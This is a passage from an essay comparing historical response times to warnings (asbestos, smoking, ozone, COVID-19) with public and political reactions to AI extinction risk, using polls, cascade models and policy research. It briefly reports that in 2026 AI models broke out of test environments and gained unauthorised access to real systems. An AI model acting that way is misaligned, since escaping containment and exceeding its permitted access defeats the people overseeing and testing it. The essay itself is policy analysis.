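The conditions were unusually favourable because the field was small, most of its money came from one funder, and few companies had yet invested in it. The AI company employees who asked in *Pacing the Frontier* for the option to gain time worked for competing companies with billions of dollars at stake, and no single funder could make them all stop. The accidents that the earlier guidelines were meant to prevent never happened, and the institutes relaxed those guidelines within a few years. People still disagree about whether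 the rules were a sensible precaution or an expensive response to a danger that did not exist.

### COVID-19: weeks were too slow

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China locked the city down on 23 January. The United States barred most travellers from China in early February, but the virus was already spreading by then. By mid-March, about nine in ten Americans were following news of the outbreak at least fairly closely, according to a Pew survey. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March.

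Eleven weeks from first warning to stay-at-home order was much faster than the response in the other cases, but it was still too slow, because early infections were doubling about every three days in many places. At that rate, a two-week delay multiplies infections by about 25. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told British MPs in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the country's death toll. People also find this kind of growth hard to picture, so they underestimate the harm of waiting another week.

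COVID-19 is the only one of these dangers that grew on a timescale of days. Smoking in the United States did not double several times while Congress debated a warning label. AI's growth falls somewhere between the two. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, a response as quick as the American aerosol ban would take about four years, or 11 doublings. A longer time horizon doesn't make AI proportionally more dangerous, but a government could spend those four years writing rules for systems that no longer resemble the ones in use.

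### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers a broader set of cases than the handful of famous ones above. Its first volume (2001) covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and mad cow disease. According to the volume's summary chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, governments in many cases took years or decades to act effectively after someone identified a problem, and in some cases they took more than a century.

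Scientific ignorance explains only part of the delay. In many of the cases, adequate information existed long before regulators acted, but it either didn't reach decision-makers or they discounted it. Researchers also failed to look for evidence of harm. After mad cow disease appeared in British cattle in 1986, the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of certain kinds of spread. Officials mistook this lack of evidence of harm for evidence that there was none. Research into whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did.

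Asbestos is one of the slowest examples. The agency dates the first clear warning to 1898. The Independent recounts that a year later, a London doctor named Murray treated a man whose lungs were scarred by asbestos. British factory inspectors found grounds for suspicion around 1910, but official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to do more. Britain introduced its first dust rules for asbestos factories in 1931. The Independent says proper regulation took more than 80 years, during which builders put asbestos into homes, schools and ships.

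The 2013 volume lists several reasons for such delays: the problems were new, officials evaluated the evidence badly, companies and established scientists resisted, and institutions preferred the status quo. The first volume adds that prevention costs identifiable people money now, while the harm from inaction usually comes later and falls on people who may not know they are at risk. Politicians who delay therefore seldom face consequences. The same problem arises with AI, since a company can calculate what a pause would cost it this year but cannot be billed for raising the chance of catastrophe.

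### How often are the alarms false?

If most alarms turned out to be false, waiting would often be wise. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested whether most are false by collecting 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk didn't exist.

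Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions: a response to a corn disease in 1971, American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, and American reluctance to allow food irradiation. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive forests. The evidence on another third remained uncertain. Most of the rest fell into categories such as alarms that no regulator had acted on. Hansen and Tickner concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

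That conclusion is too strong. The figure of four out of 88 measures how often complaints of overreaction held up, not how often warnings are false. To measure that, someone would have to list warnings as they were issued, including those since forgotten. If half of the undecided third also proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 18. The agency was also making a case for precaution, although it had asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms for its first volume and received none that it considered suitable. Its 2001 conclusions also accepted that "over-precaution can also be expensive".

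The definition also leaves out public scares that didn't change the law, which are the most relevant ones here. In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no such link, and ten of the 1998 study's authors withdrew their support for that interpretation in 2004. By then, MMR coverage among two-year-olds in England had fallen from about 92% to 80%. By 2008, measles was again circulating continuously in England and Wales. Because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner count the episode as an unregulated alarm instead of a false one.

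How quickly a warning spreads is a poor guide to whether it is true. A frightening but false claim about a vaccine, based on 12 children, changed parents' behaviour within a few years, while evidence from hundreds of patients that smoking causes lung cancer failed to convince most Americans for more than a decade. The vaccine claim involved children, and parents could act on it by skipping an appointment, whereas smokers had to give up something they enjoyed.

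Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from previous delays, as they did with swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Vaccine had come too late for many people in both 1957 and 1968, so this time the government moved within two months to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. The committee never properly discussed this, partly because its leaders feared that distribution would take too long once an epidemic began. Stockpiling would have let officials wait without exposing 40 million people to the vaccine's side effects. The closest equivalent for AI would be to build the tools for a pause before deciding whether to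 use them.

### What separated fast responses from slow ones

Several things seem to have made the difference, but none of them worked every time.

A visible victim or image helped raise concern about nuclear fallout, and the ozone hole probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. But the United States banned CFC sprays before the hole was discovered. In Minamata, Japan, mercury from a chemical factory disabled and killed people who ate local fish. Doctors identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to the factory's waste. Although the victims were plain to see, the government cared more about industrial growth, and it neither stopped the pollution nor banned eating the fish. The factory abandoned the process that produced the mercury waste only in 1968.

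Cheap substitutes made it easier to give up CFC sprays. Andersen and colleagues report that the alternatives cost so much less that Mexico's industry switched without waiting for a treaty. But for refrigerators and many other products, good substitutes didn't exist when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. An expert team estimated that year that the replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. Dugoua (2021) found that few patents or scientific articles on CFC substitutes appeared before 1987, and their number wasn't growing, which suggests that the treaty helped create the substitutes. Leaded petrol shows that having a substitute isn't enough. An equally effective alcohol additive existed in 1925, when experts warned about lead, but most countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s or later.

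An agreement is easier to reach and enforce when there are few producers. Three governments carried out nearly all the nuclear tests before 1960. CFCs had a limited range of uses, and the companies that made them also sold other chemicals. By contrast, Legal Planet's *Climate Change Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that most of the economy depends on fossil fuels and many large companies sell little else. But even a single producer can be an obstacle if it is powerful enough, as in Minamata.

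Organised opposition slowed action on tobacco and climate change. It delayed action on ozone depletion less, partly because companies disagreed with each other and partly, Andersen and colleagues argue, because trusted scientists made the effort to explain their findings to companies and governments.

Sunstein explains the difference between Montreal and Kyoto more simply, as a matter of national self-interest. American officials calculated that the Montreal Protocol would prevent so many skin cancers that cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if no other country followed. Influential estimates of the Kyoto Protocol suggested that the United States would pay a lot and gain little, even if everyone complied. Self-interest helps to explain why awareness of the greenhouse effect produced so little American law, though not why the public cared about one problem sooner than the other.

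AI resembles ozone on only some of these points. The most capable systems come from a few companies, as CFCs did, and some of those companies' staff are calling for restraint. But frontier models have no cheap substitute, and no loss-of-control catastrophe has produced visible victims. Whether AI is more like ozone or climate depends heavily on whether a country would become safer by slowing down alone. An American slowdown would be worthwhile on its own, as cutting CFCs was, if most of the danger to Americans comes from American labs. But if a Chinese lab would soon build the same system anyway, the incentives look more like those of the Kyoto Protocol.

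### How far to trust the intervals

Historians write about the warnings that came true. Nobody knows how many other warnings people investigated and forgot, so these cases don't show how likely a given warning is to be right. They probably also exaggerate typical delays, because historians rarely write about a hazard that officials dealt with quietly in six months.

The starting dates depend on hindsight. Counting from a German doctor's 1939 study linking smoking to lung cancer would make the interval for smoking 26 years instead of 15. The end dates are just as flexible. The interval for climate change is 11 years if counted from the National Academy's report to Finland's introduction of a carbon tax in 1990, but 109 years if counted from the first calculations of global warming in 1896 to the start of the Kyoto Protocol. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new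 research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency asked its authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times". This standard is fair to the officials, but it doesn't determine which early clue should count as a warning.

The middle dates in the table below are the least comparable, because some mark when people heard about a danger, some when they believed in it, and some when they changed what they bought. For smoking, the choice between these measures moves the date by at least nine years.

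| Danger | First credible warning | Most of the public aware or convinced | First binding measure | Warning to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | Before opinion polls existed | 1931, British factory rules | 33 years |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1988, 58% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect | 2005, Kyoto Protocol in force | 26 years |
| Smoking | 1950 | 1963, 53% of Americans thought it a cause of lung cancer | 1965, US law on pack labels | 15 years |
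| Nuclear fallout | 1954 | 1957, about half of Americans saw a real danger | 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 years |
| CFCs and ozone | 1974 | Mid-1970s, judging by US aerosol sales | 1978, US ban on most CFC sprays | 4 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Not before the rules | 1976, US guidelines for funded research | 2 years |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | By mid-March 2020, about 89% of Americans were following the news | March 2020, first US statewide stay-at-home order | 11 weeks |

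The delays came at different stages. With smoking, 13 of the 15 years passed before a lasting majority believed the warning, and the law followed two years later. With climate change, 17 of the 26 years came after most Americans had heard of the problem. Convincing the public sooner might have saved many smokers' lives, but a similar campaign on climate would still have faced resistance from governments that expected to lose by acting.

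## Do visible advances and accidents alert people in time?

In several of these cases, public opinion barely moved for years and then shifted quickly, as American awareness of the greenhouse effect did in 1988. If opinion about AI can shift that quickly, people could become worried much sooner than the flat polls since 2023 suggest. But an advance or an accident would have to trigger the shift while there is still time to act.

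### How one person can stop a riot

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple explanation for sudden shifts in behaviour. People often join in only once enough others have, and a person's threshold is the number of others who must act first. Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 smashes a window without any encouragement, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in. Two rioters are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

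If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still smashes a window, but nobody joins in because nobody has a threshold of 1. The original crowd would have rioted, even though a survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds' attitudes.

Crowds with less regular thresholds can behave the same way. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, where x is also a share of the crowd. If a share x is rioting now, a share F(x) will riot next, so the riot stops growing at the first point where F(x) = x. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. The riot stops at about 6% of the crowd when the standard deviation is 12.2 percentage points, but spreads to almost everyone when it is 12.3.

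Saying that AI might kill everyone can be embarrassing, so people probably have thresholds for that too. An engineer might say it only after ten colleagues have, and a senator only after a party leader. Polls don't measure these thresholds because they ask people privately what they believe. The flat polls could mean that opinion is stuck or that a few more people speaking up would start a cascade.

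Damon Centola and colleagues tested in 2018 how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, the software paired people up, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked them to name it. Partners earned money if their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a minority who always used a different one. Minorities below about 25% of the group converted hardly anyone, while larger ones won over most of the group, and in one case a single extra person was enough to change the outcome.

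The 25% tipping point in Centola's experiment doesn't necessarily hold for public opinion. Participants had no feelings about what to call a stranger's face, and they were paid to agree. In the researchers' model, the tipping point is higher when people remember more past rounds. Centola's minority also pressed their case in every round, which takes more commitment than holding an opinion. In The Argument's poll, 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, which is above the 25% threshold, but only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues.

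### Warnings get louder or quieter as they travel

In 1999, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described what they called availability cascades. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Each news story about a danger therefore makes it seem more likely, so people talk about it more, which leads to more stories. People who doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid seeming heartless, which adds to the effect.

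One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples of an availability cascade was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Alarm about it spread across the country from 1978 and helped bring about a federal law on toxic waste in 1980. They argued that the evidence of harm to residents never justified the alarm. Availability cascades can make people act quickly, but they spread poorly supported warnings just as easily as well-supported ones.

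In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader account, the social amplification of risk. News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials and friends, who can each make the hazard seem more or less serious. After scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine in 1987, four people died, but more than 100,000 queued for radiation checks. Radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancers a year but attracts little attention.

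Some responses to AI warnings have turned attention to present harms, and some coverage has overstated public fear. When Geoffrey Hinton spoke out in 2023, Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* responded that the real risks were already here, in the form of bias, discrimination and misinformation. A September 2026 POLITICO poll asked about the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity; 17% said it was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all three groups as fearful, though two in five of those people had chosen "moderate".

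### Why alarm fades

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and then fades. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem first exists with little public notice. Then an event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem. Next they learn what a solution would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. Interest declines, and finally public attention moves to another problem.

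Downs thought this was most likely when a minority suffers from the problem, the majority benefits from whatever causes it, and the subject stops being exciting. AI currently meets the first two conditions. In an October 2025 YouGov survey cited by SmarterArticles, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, but 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. AI may not meet the third, because companies release something new every few months.

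The fall in American concern about extinction between April 2023 and late 2024, and its later recovery, looks like an example of this cycle. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a much steeper decline. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This drop is so much larger than the one in American polls that a change in the question or the sample may explain part of it.

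Public attention can leave useful institutions behind when it fades. Downs noted that institutions created during the alarmed stage usually survive it, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, outlasted that year's alarm.

People also get used to the advances. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Kelly Opp of Albuquerque says that AI would keep progressing once it had started, adding, "So the speed doesn't really bother me". Small accidents may reassure people. *Cognitive biases* describes how people who have lived through minor floods treat them as the worst that can happen, and so prepare only for minor floods. If several AI systems misbehave and little harm follows, people could likewise conclude that AI accidents won't get any worse.

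### Underestimating what comes next

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly readings of an imaginary pollution index, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. If the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

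Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic were more encouraging. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans tended to imagine cases rising by a similar number each day, but that correcting this mistake made them more willing to support social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when told how many days cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate.

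The same mistake would produce large errors about AI. If a time horizon is now 16 hours and has been doubling every 131 days, it was about 2.3 hours a year ago. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount each year, about 14 hours, would predict 43 hours in two years. Continued doubling would make it about 760. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists this bias among the reasons that warnings of extinction fail to move people. Many Americans expect even less progress than a straight line would predict. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, they expected AI to do science about as well in ten years as it does now.

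### The argument that no alarm will ring

If people misjudge gradual change, a dramatic event may not alert them in time either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for longer than almost anyone, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that it won't. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The argument starts from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Of the students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Each person tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and took the others' calm as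 a sign that nothing was wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by solving this social problem. Most alarms are false, so a ringing bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears the bell and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI advance can't alert people in time, because people can always dispute what it means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts also struggle to judge when a breakthrough is near. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Researchers tend to judge how far off AGI is by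 how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a clear sign would help much, because institutions that ignore a large danger rarely become competent after another warning. The asbestos and Minamata cases fit this view, but the ozone case doesn't, since American regulators rejected a petition against CFC sprays in 1975 but banned most of them three years later.

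### The case for a slower kind of alarm

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, disputed the premise, pointing out that fire alarms don't reliably get people out of buildings (Grace, 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a high-visibility vest told them to.

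Grace thinks people usually respond to danger by talking to each other. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another wonders if it's smoke, and a third gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Each person who walks out makes it easier for the next to follow, as in Granovetter's square. Scientists and governments acted this way on the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, though no single event settled the matter. Grace admits that this process doesn't seem clearly adequate for AI.

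Two of Grace's other points help in judging what happened in 2023 and 2026. First, a respected person's warning can work more like a fire alarm than a technical feat does, because that person takes responsibility for the judgement. Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably closer to a fire alarm than a computer winning at Go was. Second, people build fire alarms in advance, as an American task force did in 1975 when it agreed what evidence would trigger limits on CFCs.

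In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent revolution, and others expected resources to run out, or computers to fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks forecasters make this mistake because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it.

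The response to the Y2K bug is a good example of foresight, but the problem had features that AI lacks. Everyone knew the deadline to the second, every company could test its own machines, and a company that did nothing would itself suffer. The discussion of Schubert's post also includes a counterexample, the Second World War, which people saw coming but didn't prevent. Schubert's argument is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic about foreseeable disasters, but it doesn't show whether AI will turn out like the bug or the war.

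*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will act before a disaster once they understand that AI could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. That comparison is not very comforting, because the governments that recognised this power earliest responded by building the weapons.

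### How much time a warning shot would leave

An accident that persuades people might still leave little time to act. Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI governance, uses the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which enough of the relevant people are worried for drastic measures to be possible, though not certain. Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders' support, while a national law might need the support of politicians and voters. Guest warns that the events most likely to bring about such a moment, such as an AI system causing a large disaster, require very capable AI. AI that could cause an irreversible disaster might follow soon after.

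Suppose a system that people could never regain control of needs a time horizon eight times as long as one that causes a shocking but limited accident. That is three doublings, so people would have about 13 months between the two at one doubling every 131 days, or about nine months at one every 89 days. Even the quick American ban on CFC sprays took four years. The factor of eight is invented, and a time horizon doesn't measure danger, but the gap would have to be enormous to leave time for a response at ordinary speed.

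Milder incidents can come earlier. This is the best hope for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive gradually enough for institutions to adapt. But milder incidents are also easier to dismiss.

People can also notice a warning and respond in the wrong way. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans were frightened, and their government responded by spending heavily on science and rockets. An alarming advance by a Chinese AI company could similarly lead the United States to speed up its own AI development, even if the advance showed that the technology was dangerous.

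### What moved opinion in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Later that March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many others called for a temporary halt to developing more powerful systems. Hinton's warning came at the start of May, and the statement on extinction followed on 30 May.

ChatGPT's release didn't alarm Americans straight away. When Pew surveyed them about two weeks later, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed since 2021. That share had jumped to 52% by early August 2023, after people tried chatbots, companies raced to release them and prominent scientists began to speak out. Pew ran no survey in between that could separate these causes.

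*Red teaming existential risk from AI* suggests that the public's worry reflects a general aversion to new technology, which people also showed towards nuclear fission and genetic engineering. That might explain why many people dislike AI, but not why the share who were mainly concerned rose by 14 percentage points in eight months. At least one expert was worried more by the companies' behaviour than by the technology. According to *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus still doubted that language models were really intelligent, but became more worried after OpenAI and Microsoft released theirs quickly and pushed Google to hurry.

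The extinction statement had no lasting effect on the one poll that asked about AI ending the human race. YouGov found no more concern in November 2023 than in April, though concern could have risen in June and fallen again by the autumn. The open letter came out before YouGov's first survey, so these polls would have missed any rise in concern that it caused.

### What moved opinion in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests. These events were mild warning shots, alarming but far short of a catastrophe.

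On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in 2024. Views overstate the audience because the same person can be counted several times, but that doesn't explain a 28-fold difference.

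The response inside the industry looks like Granovetter's cascade. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science team. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower gains in capability. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each endorsed its direction, according to SmarterArticles.

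Leike's resignation had started nothing comparable, so the response to Coxon probably depended on how ready others were to agree rather than on who acted first. Agreeing with Coxon was easier than agreeing with Leike had been, because it came after the summer's incidents and many employees were already on record as wanting the option to buy time. Amodei may have been planning the essay anyway.

It is much less clear that public opinion changed. The table compares the nearest available polls before and after each event, using the same question each time.

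| Event | Pollster and answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 37%, 2021 | 38%, December 2022 |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Existential Risk Observatory: named AI unprompted | 7%, December 2022 | 12%, April 2023 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 |
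| Mythos restricted and agents misbehaving, April to summer 2026 | Existential Risk Observatory: named AI unprompted | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, August 2026 |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

The clearest rise was in the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction, and it came before Coxon resigned. Mythos and the summer's incidents probably contributed, but there were only two surveys, one at the start of the period and one at the end, so some of the rise may have come before those events. The public already knew more about the danger when Coxon spoke than it had a year earlier, which may be another reason the posts spread so far.

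The two polls that SmarterArticles compares don't show that "the belief rose on cue" after the resignation, because they asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of respondents said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The mid-September poll asked about the size of the risk, and its 63% includes people who called the risk moderate, who may still think the outcome unlikely. If only those who called the risk significant or almost certain are counted, the second figure is 37%, and belief appears to have fallen.

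Views on the pace of AI hardly changed either. *Artificial Debates* had reported by July that 65% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Ortutay and Sanders put the figure at 64% in late September. These figures come from different polls, so comparing them could miss a change of a few points, but is unlikely to miss a large swing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published ten days after the resignation, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

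YouGov recorded growing worry in Britain after that week in September, and American liberals were far more worried about extinction than in 2023, though no poll shows how much of that increase came after the resignation. Grace's account would also predict a reaction limited to one side of politics, because once enough people have walked out of the building, those outside and those still inside start to see themselves as opposing groups, and joining either becomes a matter of loyalty. On 11 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and he soon began calling such fears a hoax.

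Yudkowsky wrongly expected that, near the end, the heads of major AI groups would still be mocking these worries and sceptics would still be pointing out that AI couldn't hold a sensible conversation. But he was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. People still did not agree that it was time to act after a company restricted its own model, AI agents broke into real systems and the industry's leaders called for restraint. About half of the Americans in the POLITICO poll thought the leaders issuing the warnings sincerely believed them, and some critics have long treated such warnings as advertising.

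Grace's idea of gradual escalation fits this period better than the idea of a missing fire alarm, at least among insiders. Their public position went from a single sentence about extinction in May 2023 to a call for slower progress in September 2026. Over the same period, the longest time horizon of any AI system rose from 3.5 minutes to more than 16 hours.

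## How long do governments take to act once people are worried?

Even when insiders and voters agree that something is dangerous, governments still have to write, pass and enforce rules. The number of years this takes is L in the inequality A + L < D. L was about two years for American cigarette labels and 17 for the Kyoto Protocol. Political scientists have several explanations for why L varies so much, and the first AI laws are now old enough for us to measure L for them too.

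### Why rules come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, since people will often get them wrong. Loss of control over AI would be an extreme case of the dilemma, because conclusive evidence of the harm might arrive only once the harm was irreversible.

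In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described the "pacing problem", the growing gap between technology and the law. He gave two causes. Legislators write laws for the technology of the day, and the wording stays fixed while the technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to update the law.

California's law on frontier AI illustrates the first cause. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Within a year, the law may have stopped covering some of the most powerful models. State officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would still have to pass them.

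### Long waits and sudden changes

John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on American health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon concluded that laws change when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. Kingdon called this a policy window. These windows usually close quickly because attention moves on or the people in office change.

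The American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 fit this theory well. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. By mid-June 2002, Senator Paul Sarbanes had steered an auditing bill through committee, but its prospects were uncertain. On 25 June, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 less than three weeks later, and President Bush signed a version of it on 30 July. Congress could act within weeks partly because Sarbanes had already drafted the bill.

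Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking over several decades for *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that small circles of officials and companies usually run a policy while few outsiders pay attention, so it changes little. Policy can change a great deal in a few years if outsiders get involved, often because the issue's image has worsened. With colleagues, they later found the same pattern in the US federal budget. Most programmes' budgets barely changed in most years and a few changed enormously, whereas yearly changes would follow a bell curve if governments adjusted steadily to events.

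The average delay is therefore a poor forecast for any one law. Suppose a window for AI legislation has a 15% chance of opening each year (an invented figure). The average wait would be nearly seven years, but the window would have a 28% chance of opening within two years and a 20% chance of still being closed after ten.

### How often opinion becomes law

In a 1983 paper, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro used repeated poll questions to identify 357 significant shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. By a year after the shift, policy had moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%. Policy was more likely to follow large shifts.

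By this method, the rise in American worry about AI in 2023 would count as a success. The share of people more concerned than excited jumped to 52% by August, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the public was about as worried as before, and a study that tracked policy for only a year would have missed this.

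In 2003, Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of how public opinion affects policy. Opinion had some effect in about three-quarters of the tests and a substantial effect in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues the public cared more about. Burstein warned that researchers mostly study issues the public cares about, so opinion probably has less influence on other issues. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states. They found that state law matched the majority's view only about half the time, and that it also matched more often on issues the public cared more about.

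Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no effect.

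Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things, so their separate influence is hard to measure. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, so the middle class did almost as well. But the critics did not dispute that the American system favours the status quo. Even when about 80% of the public supported a change, the government adopted it only 43% of the time.

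About eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. If as many supported a specific law, its chance of passing within four years would be slightly below half, based on the historical record. The chance is probably lower for AI, because people who agree on the goal may disagree about the law.

### Two speeds in Europe

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023. The act came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later.

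The Act's strictest duties for companies concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need to comply with the duties weren't ready. If the EU keeps to the new dates, the process will have taken six years and seven months, or seven years and three months for AI inside products. The 16-month delay to December 2027 is long enough for time horizons to grow about thirteenfold if they double every 131 days.

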